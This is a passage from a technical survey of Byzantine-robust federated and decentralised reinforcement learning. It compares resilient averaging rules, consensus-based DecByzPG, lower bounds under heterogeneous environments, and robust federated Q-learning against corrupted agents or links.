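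Ganesh and colleagues do not reject vectors beyond a fixed distance. Their server can use any aggregation rule that meets a condition called resilient averaging. Farhadkhani, Guerraoui and colleagues (2022), in *Byzantine Machine Learning Made Easy By Resilient Averaging of Momentums*, defined it for supervised learning. Suppose at most $f$ of the $K$ agents are Byzantine. A rule $F$ is an $(f,\lambda)$-resilient average if, for any $K$ vectors and every subgroup $S$ of $K-f$ of them,

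$$\|F(\mu_1,\dots,\mu_K)-\bar\mu_S\|\le\lambda\max_{i,j\in S}\|\mu_i-\mu_j\| ,$$

where $\bar\mu_S$ is the subgroup's mean. With three attackers among ten agents there are 120 such subgroups, and one of them consists of the seven honest agents. The server doesn't know which one, but it doesn't have to, because the condition covers them all.

The condition depends on the spread of the honest vectors rather than on $\sigma$, so the guarantee tightens as the noise falls, without requiring an estimate of it. If the honest vectors are identical, the output must equal them. FedPG-BR's filter violates the condition for every $\lambda$, because it accepts false vectors within a fixed radius however closely the honest ones agree.

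Minimum diameter averaging is one rule that satisfies the condition. The server checks every subgroup of $K-f$ vectors, picks the one with the smallest diameter (the largest distance between two members), and returns its mean. The chosen subgroup shares at least one vector with the honest subgroup, and swapping at most $f$ vectors turns one into the other. In each swap, the old vector is within the chosen diameter of the shared vector, and the new one is within the honest diameter of it. The chosen diameter is no larger than the honest one, so the two swapped vectors are at most two honest diameters apart. The means therefore differ by at most $2f/(K-f)$ honest diameters.

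No rule can get below $f/(K-f)$. Suppose $K-f$ agents send 0 and $f$ agents send 1. The zeros form a subgroup with diameter 0, so the output must be 0. The $f$ ones and $K-2f$ of the zeros form another subgroup, with diameter 1 and a mean that is $f/(K-f)$ away from that output.

Farhadkhani and colleagues worked out $\lambda$ for six rules. In the table, $\Delta$ is the smaller of $2\sqrt{K-f}$ and $\sqrt d$. The numbers are for three attackers among ten agents and a policy with many parameters.

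| Rule | $\lambda$ | Three in ten | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum diameter averaging | $2f/(K-f)$ | 0.86 | exponential in $K$ |
| Geometric median | $1+(K-f)/\sqrt{K(K-2f)}$ | 2.11 | about $Kd$ per approximation step |
| Trimmed mean | $f\Delta/(K-f)$ | 2.27 | about $Kd$ |
| A variant of Krum | $1+\sqrt{(K-f)/(K-2f)}$ | 2.32 | about $K^2d$ |
| Coordinate-wise median | $K\Delta/(2(K-f))$ | 3.78 | about $Kd$ |
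| Mean around the median | $2f\Delta/(K-f)$ | 4.54 | about $Kd$ |
| Lowest possible | $f/(K-f)$ | 0.43 | |

The mean around the median averages, in each coordinate, the $K-f$ values closest to the median. Some robust rules do not meet the condition. Centered clipping, which shortens vectors that lie far from a starting guess, may satisfy it only approximately, and the server needs $\sigma$ to set the clipping radius.

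### Resilient averaging compared with a threshold

A server that uses one of these rules does not need $\sigma$ or $\delta$. Most of the rules need $f$ instead, and their guarantees lapse if there are more than $f$ attackers. The two medians need none of these parameters. FedPG-BR with a repaired Rule 2, by contrast, needs a valid $\sigma$ but no exact count of attackers.

Neither approach always has the smaller error. In the earlier example with five vectors, minimum diameter averaging picks the three honest ones and returns $(2.17,\,1.1)$, as FedPG-BR does with $\sigma=1$. If both attackers send $(4,\,1)$ instead, their vectors and the honest vector $(3,\,1)$ lie closer together than the three honest vectors do. Minimum diameter averaging then returns $(3.67,\,1)$, which is 1.67 from the true gradient. FedPG-BR accepts all five vectors, and its error is 0.90.

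Larger groups give attackers less scope for this. In a group of ten agents, three of them Byzantine, with 16 trajectories each and honest errors at right angles to one another, as in the attack on nine agents, any two honest vectors are $0.35\sigma$ apart. Minimum diameter averaging therefore stays within $0.30\sigma$ of the honest mean. Three false vectors at the edge of FedPG-BR's narrow radius would move its average by $0.4\sigma$. The limits are looser for the rules that need less computation, at about $0.75\sigma$ for the geometric median and $0.80\sigma$ for the trimmed mean. These numbers do not rank the methods, because FedPG-BR's $0.4\sigma$ comes from one particular attack, while the figures for the other three methods are upper limits.

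The best rule in the table quickly becomes too slow as the number of agents grows. Ten agents require 120 subgroups, thirty agents with nine attackers require 14 million, and a hundred agents with thirty attackers require about $3\times10^{25}$. The trimmed mean takes little more computation than a plain average, and its $\lambda$ also falls to zero as the number of attackers does.

Minimum diameter averaging is no better than a narrow filter at preserving an honest agent's rare information. With the policy that goes left 1% of the time, if at least seven of the ten agents saw no left turn, it drops the vectors of any that did. Such an outlier also increases the diameter of the honest agents' vectors, which weakens the guarantee for every agent.

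The largest honest distance also affects the proofs. Farhadkhani and colleagues assume only bounded variance and bound the largest honest error by the sum of all honest errors, which introduces a factor of $K-f$. Ganesh and colleagues reduce that factor to a logarithm, but their proof still uses a sure bound on the error that each round contributes. The server does not need to know the value of this bound.

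Resilient averaging works best when agents also reduce their noise over time. In Farhadkhani and colleagues' scheme, each agent sends a momentum, a running average equal to $\beta$ times its previous value plus $1-\beta$ times the new gradient. At $\beta=0.99$, this eventually makes independent noise about 14 times smaller, though the average lags behind the current gradient. In their image-classification tests with four attacks, combining momentum with resilient averaging worked best, and each alone failed against some attacks. Ganesh and colleagues' running estimates use the same idea but correct for the lag.

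Ganesh and colleagues tested all six rules with ten agents, three of them adversarial. On CartPole, every rule reached the maximum return of 500 within 1,000 trajectories, whether the attackers sent noise, took random actions or reversed their gradients. On InvertedPendulum, some rules fell short of the maximum of 1,000, but all beat the plain average. Minimum diameter averaging reached the maximum under every attack. The tests did not include FedPG-BR or an attack designed specifically against the rules.

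### Learning without a trusted server

Without a server, the agents face the difficulty of the Byzantine generals again, since an attacker can send one gradient to one agent and a different gradient to the next. Even if every honest agent applies the same robust rule, their policies then drift apart. Jordan and colleagues solve this in DecByzPG, which adds a stage where the agents agree on parameters. Each iteration has four steps:

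1. All agents draw the same random number, which decides whether they sample a large or a small batch. They can use a pseudorandom generator with a shared seed.
2. Each agent computes a gradient estimate and sends it to every other agent. After a large batch this is a fresh estimate. After a small one, the agent takes its last actual step as the old direction and uses the new trajectories only to estimate how the gradient has changed.
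3. Each agent combines the vectors it received with a robust rule and updates its own parameters.
4. The agents exchange parameters for several rounds. In each round, an agent finds the tightest sufficiently large subgroup of the parameter vectors it received and replaces its own with their mean.

In step 3, the agents can randomly divide the vectors into small buckets, average each bucket, and then apply Krum or the geometric median to the averages. Jordan and colleagues require the error of this step to be proportional to $\alpha$ times the average squared distance between honest vectors. This is stricter than resilient averaging when few agents are Byzantine, because the error must fall to zero as the share of Byzantine agents does.

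Each round of step 4 at least halves the largest distance between good agents' parameters, so ten rounds reduce it about a thousandfold. These rounds can also shift the mean of those parameters by an amount proportional to the agents' initial disagreement. The low-noise estimates in step 2 keep that disagreement, and therefore the shift, small.

Removing the server lowers the tolerable share of Byzantine agents from one half to one quarter. Searching for the tightest subgroup also takes exponential time. A faster version, in which each agent averages the vectors nearest its own, tolerates less than one fifth. With thirteen agents, the limit is three attackers for the exponential search and two for the faster version. The guarantee also assumes that attackers cannot alter their stored parameters, so an agent that is Byzantine in one iteration does not carry corrupted parameters into the next.

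Unlike Fan and colleagues, Jordan and colleagues assume only bounded variance for the gradient noise, but they keep the assumption about importance weights in a slightly different form. With $\varepsilon$ as a limit on the squared gradient, each agent needs

$$O\!\left(\frac{\alpha^{3/2}}{\varepsilon^{2}}+\frac{\alpha^{1/2}}{K\varepsilon^{2}}+\frac{\alpha^{1/2}}{K^{1/2}\varepsilon^{3/2}}+\frac{1}{K\varepsilon^{3/2}}\right)$$

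trajectories. If nobody is Byzantine, only the last term remains and $K$ agents divide the work evenly. If the Byzantine fraction stays fixed, the first term dominates at $1/\varepsilon^2$. Jordan and colleagues point out that this matches plain policy gradient with a single agent. But a single agent that uses their own form of variance reduction needs only $1/\varepsilon^{3/2}$. For three attackers among thirteen, and leaving out constants, the bound favours training alone once $\varepsilon$ is below about 0.035. Federation looks better if the number of attackers stays fixed as more agents join. With one attacker and $\varepsilon=0.0001$, the bound favours joining once there are a few dozen agents.

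The paper also gives a version with a server, ByzPG, and states that its sample complexity is the last two terms of the formula. That rate seems too optimistic. Only the server samples ByzPG's small batches, so extra agents do not reduce their noise, but the step size in the theorem grows with $K$ as if they did.

The experiments are more favourable than the theory. On CartPole and LunarLander, thirteen honest agents learned faster than five, and five faster than one. Jordan and colleagues then made three of the thirteen Byzantine. These agents took random actions, sent large random vectors, or sent vectors chosen to bring the plain average close to zero. The two vector attacks badly hurt an unprotected version on CartPole. Under attack, DecByzPG learned almost as fast as the unprotected version without attackers, and in every case faster than a single agent. However, the strongest attack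 was aimed at plain averaging, so the tests do not show how DecByzPG would cope with an attacker that targets its own rules.

Agreement also requires a lot of communication. Thirteen agents send one another 156 parameter vectors in one round and 1,560 in ten, while one iteration with a server needs 26 messages. The number of rounds needed grows only logarithmically with the batch size, the number of agents and the accuracy.

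Every agent must also be able to reach every other. Optimisation methods for sparse networks relax this requirement. However, Li, Cao and Song note in *Improving the Robustness-Utility Trade-off in Decentralized Learning over Sparse Networks* that the start-up phase of existing Byzantine-resilient methods can grow as the inverse sixth power of the spectral gap, a measure of how quickly information spreads. In a large ring, doubling the number of agents cuts the gap to about a quarter, which would lengthen that phase about 4,000-fold. They propose a method to improve the trade-off between robustness and utility, but it is not specific to reinforcement learning.

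### When honest agents have different environments

Fan et al., Ganesh et al. and Jordan et al. all assume that every agent has a copy of the same environment. This assumption fails for hospitals with different patients or robots in different buildings. Each honest agent then has its own true gradient, and the natural target is the mean of these gradients.

Suppose every honest agent's true gradient lies within $\zeta$ of that mean. An honest estimate can then be up to $\sigma+\zeta$ from the mean, and two honest estimates up to $2(\sigma+\zeta)$ apart. The proofs for the vector median still work if we replace $\sigma$ with $\sigma+\zeta$ throughout. The safe filter radius grows to $4(\sigma+\zeta)$ to accommodate unusual honest agents, but this also lets an accepted false vector lie farther from the target, up to $7(\sigma+\zeta)$ away.

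Sampling more trajectories does not remove this room. The narrow selection radius becomes $T+2\zeta$, which is $3.32\sigma$ with the CartPole settings and $\zeta=\sigma$. If every agent samples four times as many trajectories, $T$ halves but the radius falls only to $2.66\sigma$. Resilient averaging has the same problem, because the honest diameter can stay near $2\zeta$ however little noise there is.

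In the left-or-right example, the tie from the two-worlds argument can occur even when seven of the ten agents are honest. Suppose left earns 11 and right earns 10 in five of the honest environments, and the rewards are swapped in the other two. The honest gradients are then 0.25 five times and −0.25 twice, with a mean of 0.107 in favour of left. If the three attackers faithfully simulate the swapped environment, the server receives five vectors near 0.25 and five near −0.25. It would receive the same ten vectors if the three attackers were in the first group and the honest mean were −0.107, so it cannot determine the sign of the honest mean.

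Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Distributed Learning*, prove a general form of this limit for supervised learning. They let honest gradients differ by an amount that may grow with the mean gradient $\bar g$:

$$\frac{1}{K-f}\sum_{k\ \text{honest}}\|g_k-\bar g\|^2\le\zeta_0^2+c^2\|\bar g\|^2 .$$

No algorithm can then give a useful guarantee unless the Byzantine fraction is below $1/(2+c^2)$. Below that point, the excess loss that an attacker can force is still at least proportional to

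$$\frac{f}{K-(2+c^2)f}\,\zeta_0^2 .$$

When three of ten agents are Byzantine, the factor multiplying $\zeta_0^2$ is 0.75 for $c=0$ and 3 for $c=1$, and no guarantee holds once $c^2$ reaches 4/3. In the left-or-right example, the honest gradients' variance is 4.4 times their squared mean. If that ratio held throughout training, the guarantees would fail once about 16% of the agents were Byzantine.

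The proof uses two scenarios in which the honest groups differ but the messages are identical. Its loss functions are strongly convex and policy returns are not, but the example shows that the cause is not specific to supervised learning. Allouah and colleagues also note that variance reduction protects well against noise but does little against differences in data.

The limit describes the worst case, and training can go better. In a regression test by Allouah and colleagues, seven honest workers held one data point each, and a robust method still learned under four kinds of attack by three Byzantine workers. *On the Gradient Heterogeneity Dynamics of Adversarially Robust Federated Regression* (2026) tracks how honest gradients diverge during training instead of bounding their difference for all parameters in advance. Its convergence bound for regression covers Byzantine fractions up to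 one half if the aggregation rule's error coefficient is of order $f/K$.

### What is known for reinforcement learning

Most research on federated reinforcement learning in differing environments does not consider attackers. *Federated Reinforcement Learning with Environment Heterogeneity* (2022) mixed a common set of state transitions with a different random set for each agent, so that one number controlled how much the environments differed. The gap between the learned policy and the optimal one grew with that number, as the paper's theorems predicted.

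Labbi, Mangold and colleagues (2026), in *On Global Convergence Rates for Federated Softmax Policy Gradient Under Heterogeneous Environments*, show that a shared policy may also have to be random to do well across environments, even though a single agent always has an optimal deterministic policy. Suppose an agent earns 1 when it leaves a room, with a discount factor of 0.99. The exit is on the left in one environment and on the right in another, and a wrong choice leaves the agent where it was. A policy that always goes left earns 0.5 on average, since it never gets out in the second environment, while a policy that tosses a coin each time earns about 0.99 in both. Labbi and colleagues also prove that federated policy gradient with local training comes close to the best average return, with a gap that depends on how much the environments differ.

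Carefully designed algorithms can remove that gap when every agent is honest. *Towards Fast Rates for Federated and Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning* (2024) introduces Fast-FedPG, whose final error contains no bias from differing rewards if the return satisfies a condition that rules out poor stationary points. Without that condition, and with differing transitions as well, Fast-FedPG still approaches a stationary point, and does so faster with more agents. The average of honest gradients is exactly the gradient of the average return, however much the gradients differ. Those differences cause unavoidable error, as in the lower bound of Allouah and colleagues, only when the server has to decide which gradients to trust.

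*MMPG*, by Cao and Lai, considers both attackers and agents with different rewards. The server multiplies each agent's policy gradient by the number of agents, then uses the geometric median of the results to estimate the sum of the original gradients. The proof assumes that each honest agent's multiplied gradient is probably close to that sum. When the agents have different goals, the bound on this distance must include the differences between them. More trajectories cannot reduce that part of the bound, and the theorem does not guarantee that the remaining error is small. In a navigation task with five agents, each with its own landmark, and two attackers, MMPG still earned more reward than plain policy gradient, which failed.

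Methods for handling differing environments can also conflict with robust aggregation. *Beyond Easy Clients* (2026), on robot navigation, accounts for the difficulty of each robot's environment and how much the robot is improving. A robot in a difficult building may send an unusual gradient that should get extra weight, but a distance filter would reject it. If robots report their own progress or the difficulty of their environments, attackers can also lie about either.

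### Q-values and other statistics

Some agents send estimates of action values instead of policy gradients. In Q-learning, $Q(s,a)$ is the expected return from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and acting optimally afterwards. If the states and actions are few enough to list in a table, the server can aggregate each entry separately. Each entry is a single number, so the server can use a median, which is easy to compute for numbers, as the robust average.

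In *Robust Federated Q-Learning with Almost No Communication*, Maity and Mitra divide training into long epochs. The server broadcasts its current Q-table, and the agents keep it fixed for the whole epoch. For each state and action, each agent averages the reward plus the discounted value of the best next action over all its samples. The honest agents' averages therefore all estimate the same number, and they get closer together as the epoch gets longer. If the agents updated their own tables during the epoch, their estimates would drift apart.

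The server then uses a median of means. It divides the agents into groups, averages the numbers within each group, and takes the median of the averages. As with the separately trained policies of Fang and colleagues, each attacker can spoil only one group. If every agent has $S$ samples of each state-action pair, the largest error in the table is of order

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{KS}}+\frac{\sqrt\alpha}{\sqrt S},$$

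apart from logarithms and the discount factor. The number of communication rounds grows only with the logarithm of $KS$.

This version lets agents sample any state and action. In *Learning from Unreliable Trajectories*, Maity and Mitra extend the method to agents that follow ordinary trajectories and replace the median of means with a trimmed mean. The second term falls from $\sqrt\alpha$ to about $\alpha\sqrt{\ln(1/\alpha)}$, or from 0.32 to 0.15 at $\alpha=0.1$. $S$ becomes the number of samples an agent can expect for the state-action pair it visits least.

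They also prove that an error of order $\alpha/\sqrt S$ is unavoidable. The proof uses a problem with a single state and action, where attackers can make two different mean rewards produce the same data.

Different agents may also see different parts of the environment. In that case, Maity and Mitra aggregate each entry only over the agents that can visit it, and they require an honest majority among those agents, not just in the whole federation. If only three of thirty hospitals ever treat a rare condition and two of those three are Byzantine, the value for that condition cannot be recovered, even though the other 28 hospitals are honest.

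When agents have private rewards and no server, even a small number of Byzantine agents generally makes it impossible to learn the exact optimal values. Lee and Panagou (2026), in *Fully Byzantine-Resilient Distributed Multi-Agent Q-Learning*, therefore study a weaker attacker that corrupts messages while the agents stay honest. The attacker can corrupt at most $F$ links in each round of communication. Agents first send their Q-values to their neighbours, then pass on what they received. An agent accepts a value only if it receives at least $3F+1$ identical copies. In the first round, each corrupted link can mislead the agents at both ends, which produces up to $2F$ false copies. Corrupted links in the second round can add $F$ more, so an agent receives at most $3F$ copies of a false value and never accepts it.

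If the network has enough overlapping paths, every agent's values converge to the optimal ones with probability 1, but each agent may have to relay all its neighbours' values to every neighbour. *Fully Byzantine-Resilient Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends protection against corrupted links to actor-critic methods, which learn a policy and a value function together. It proves that the agents come to agree on the value function and the team's average reward.

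Agents can also send summary statistics, such as an average reward and the number of samples behind it, and a malicious agent can falsify either one. If nine agents report 100 samples each and a tenth claims a million, a server that weights by sample size gives the tenth agent 99.9% of the total weight. In 2023, Yiding Chen and colleagues addressed this problem with Weighted-Clique, a robust estimator for batches of arbitrary sizes. They built it into value-iteration algorithms for problems with a table of states and actions, and proved near-optimal sample complexity for agents that explore and for agents with a fixed set of past data.
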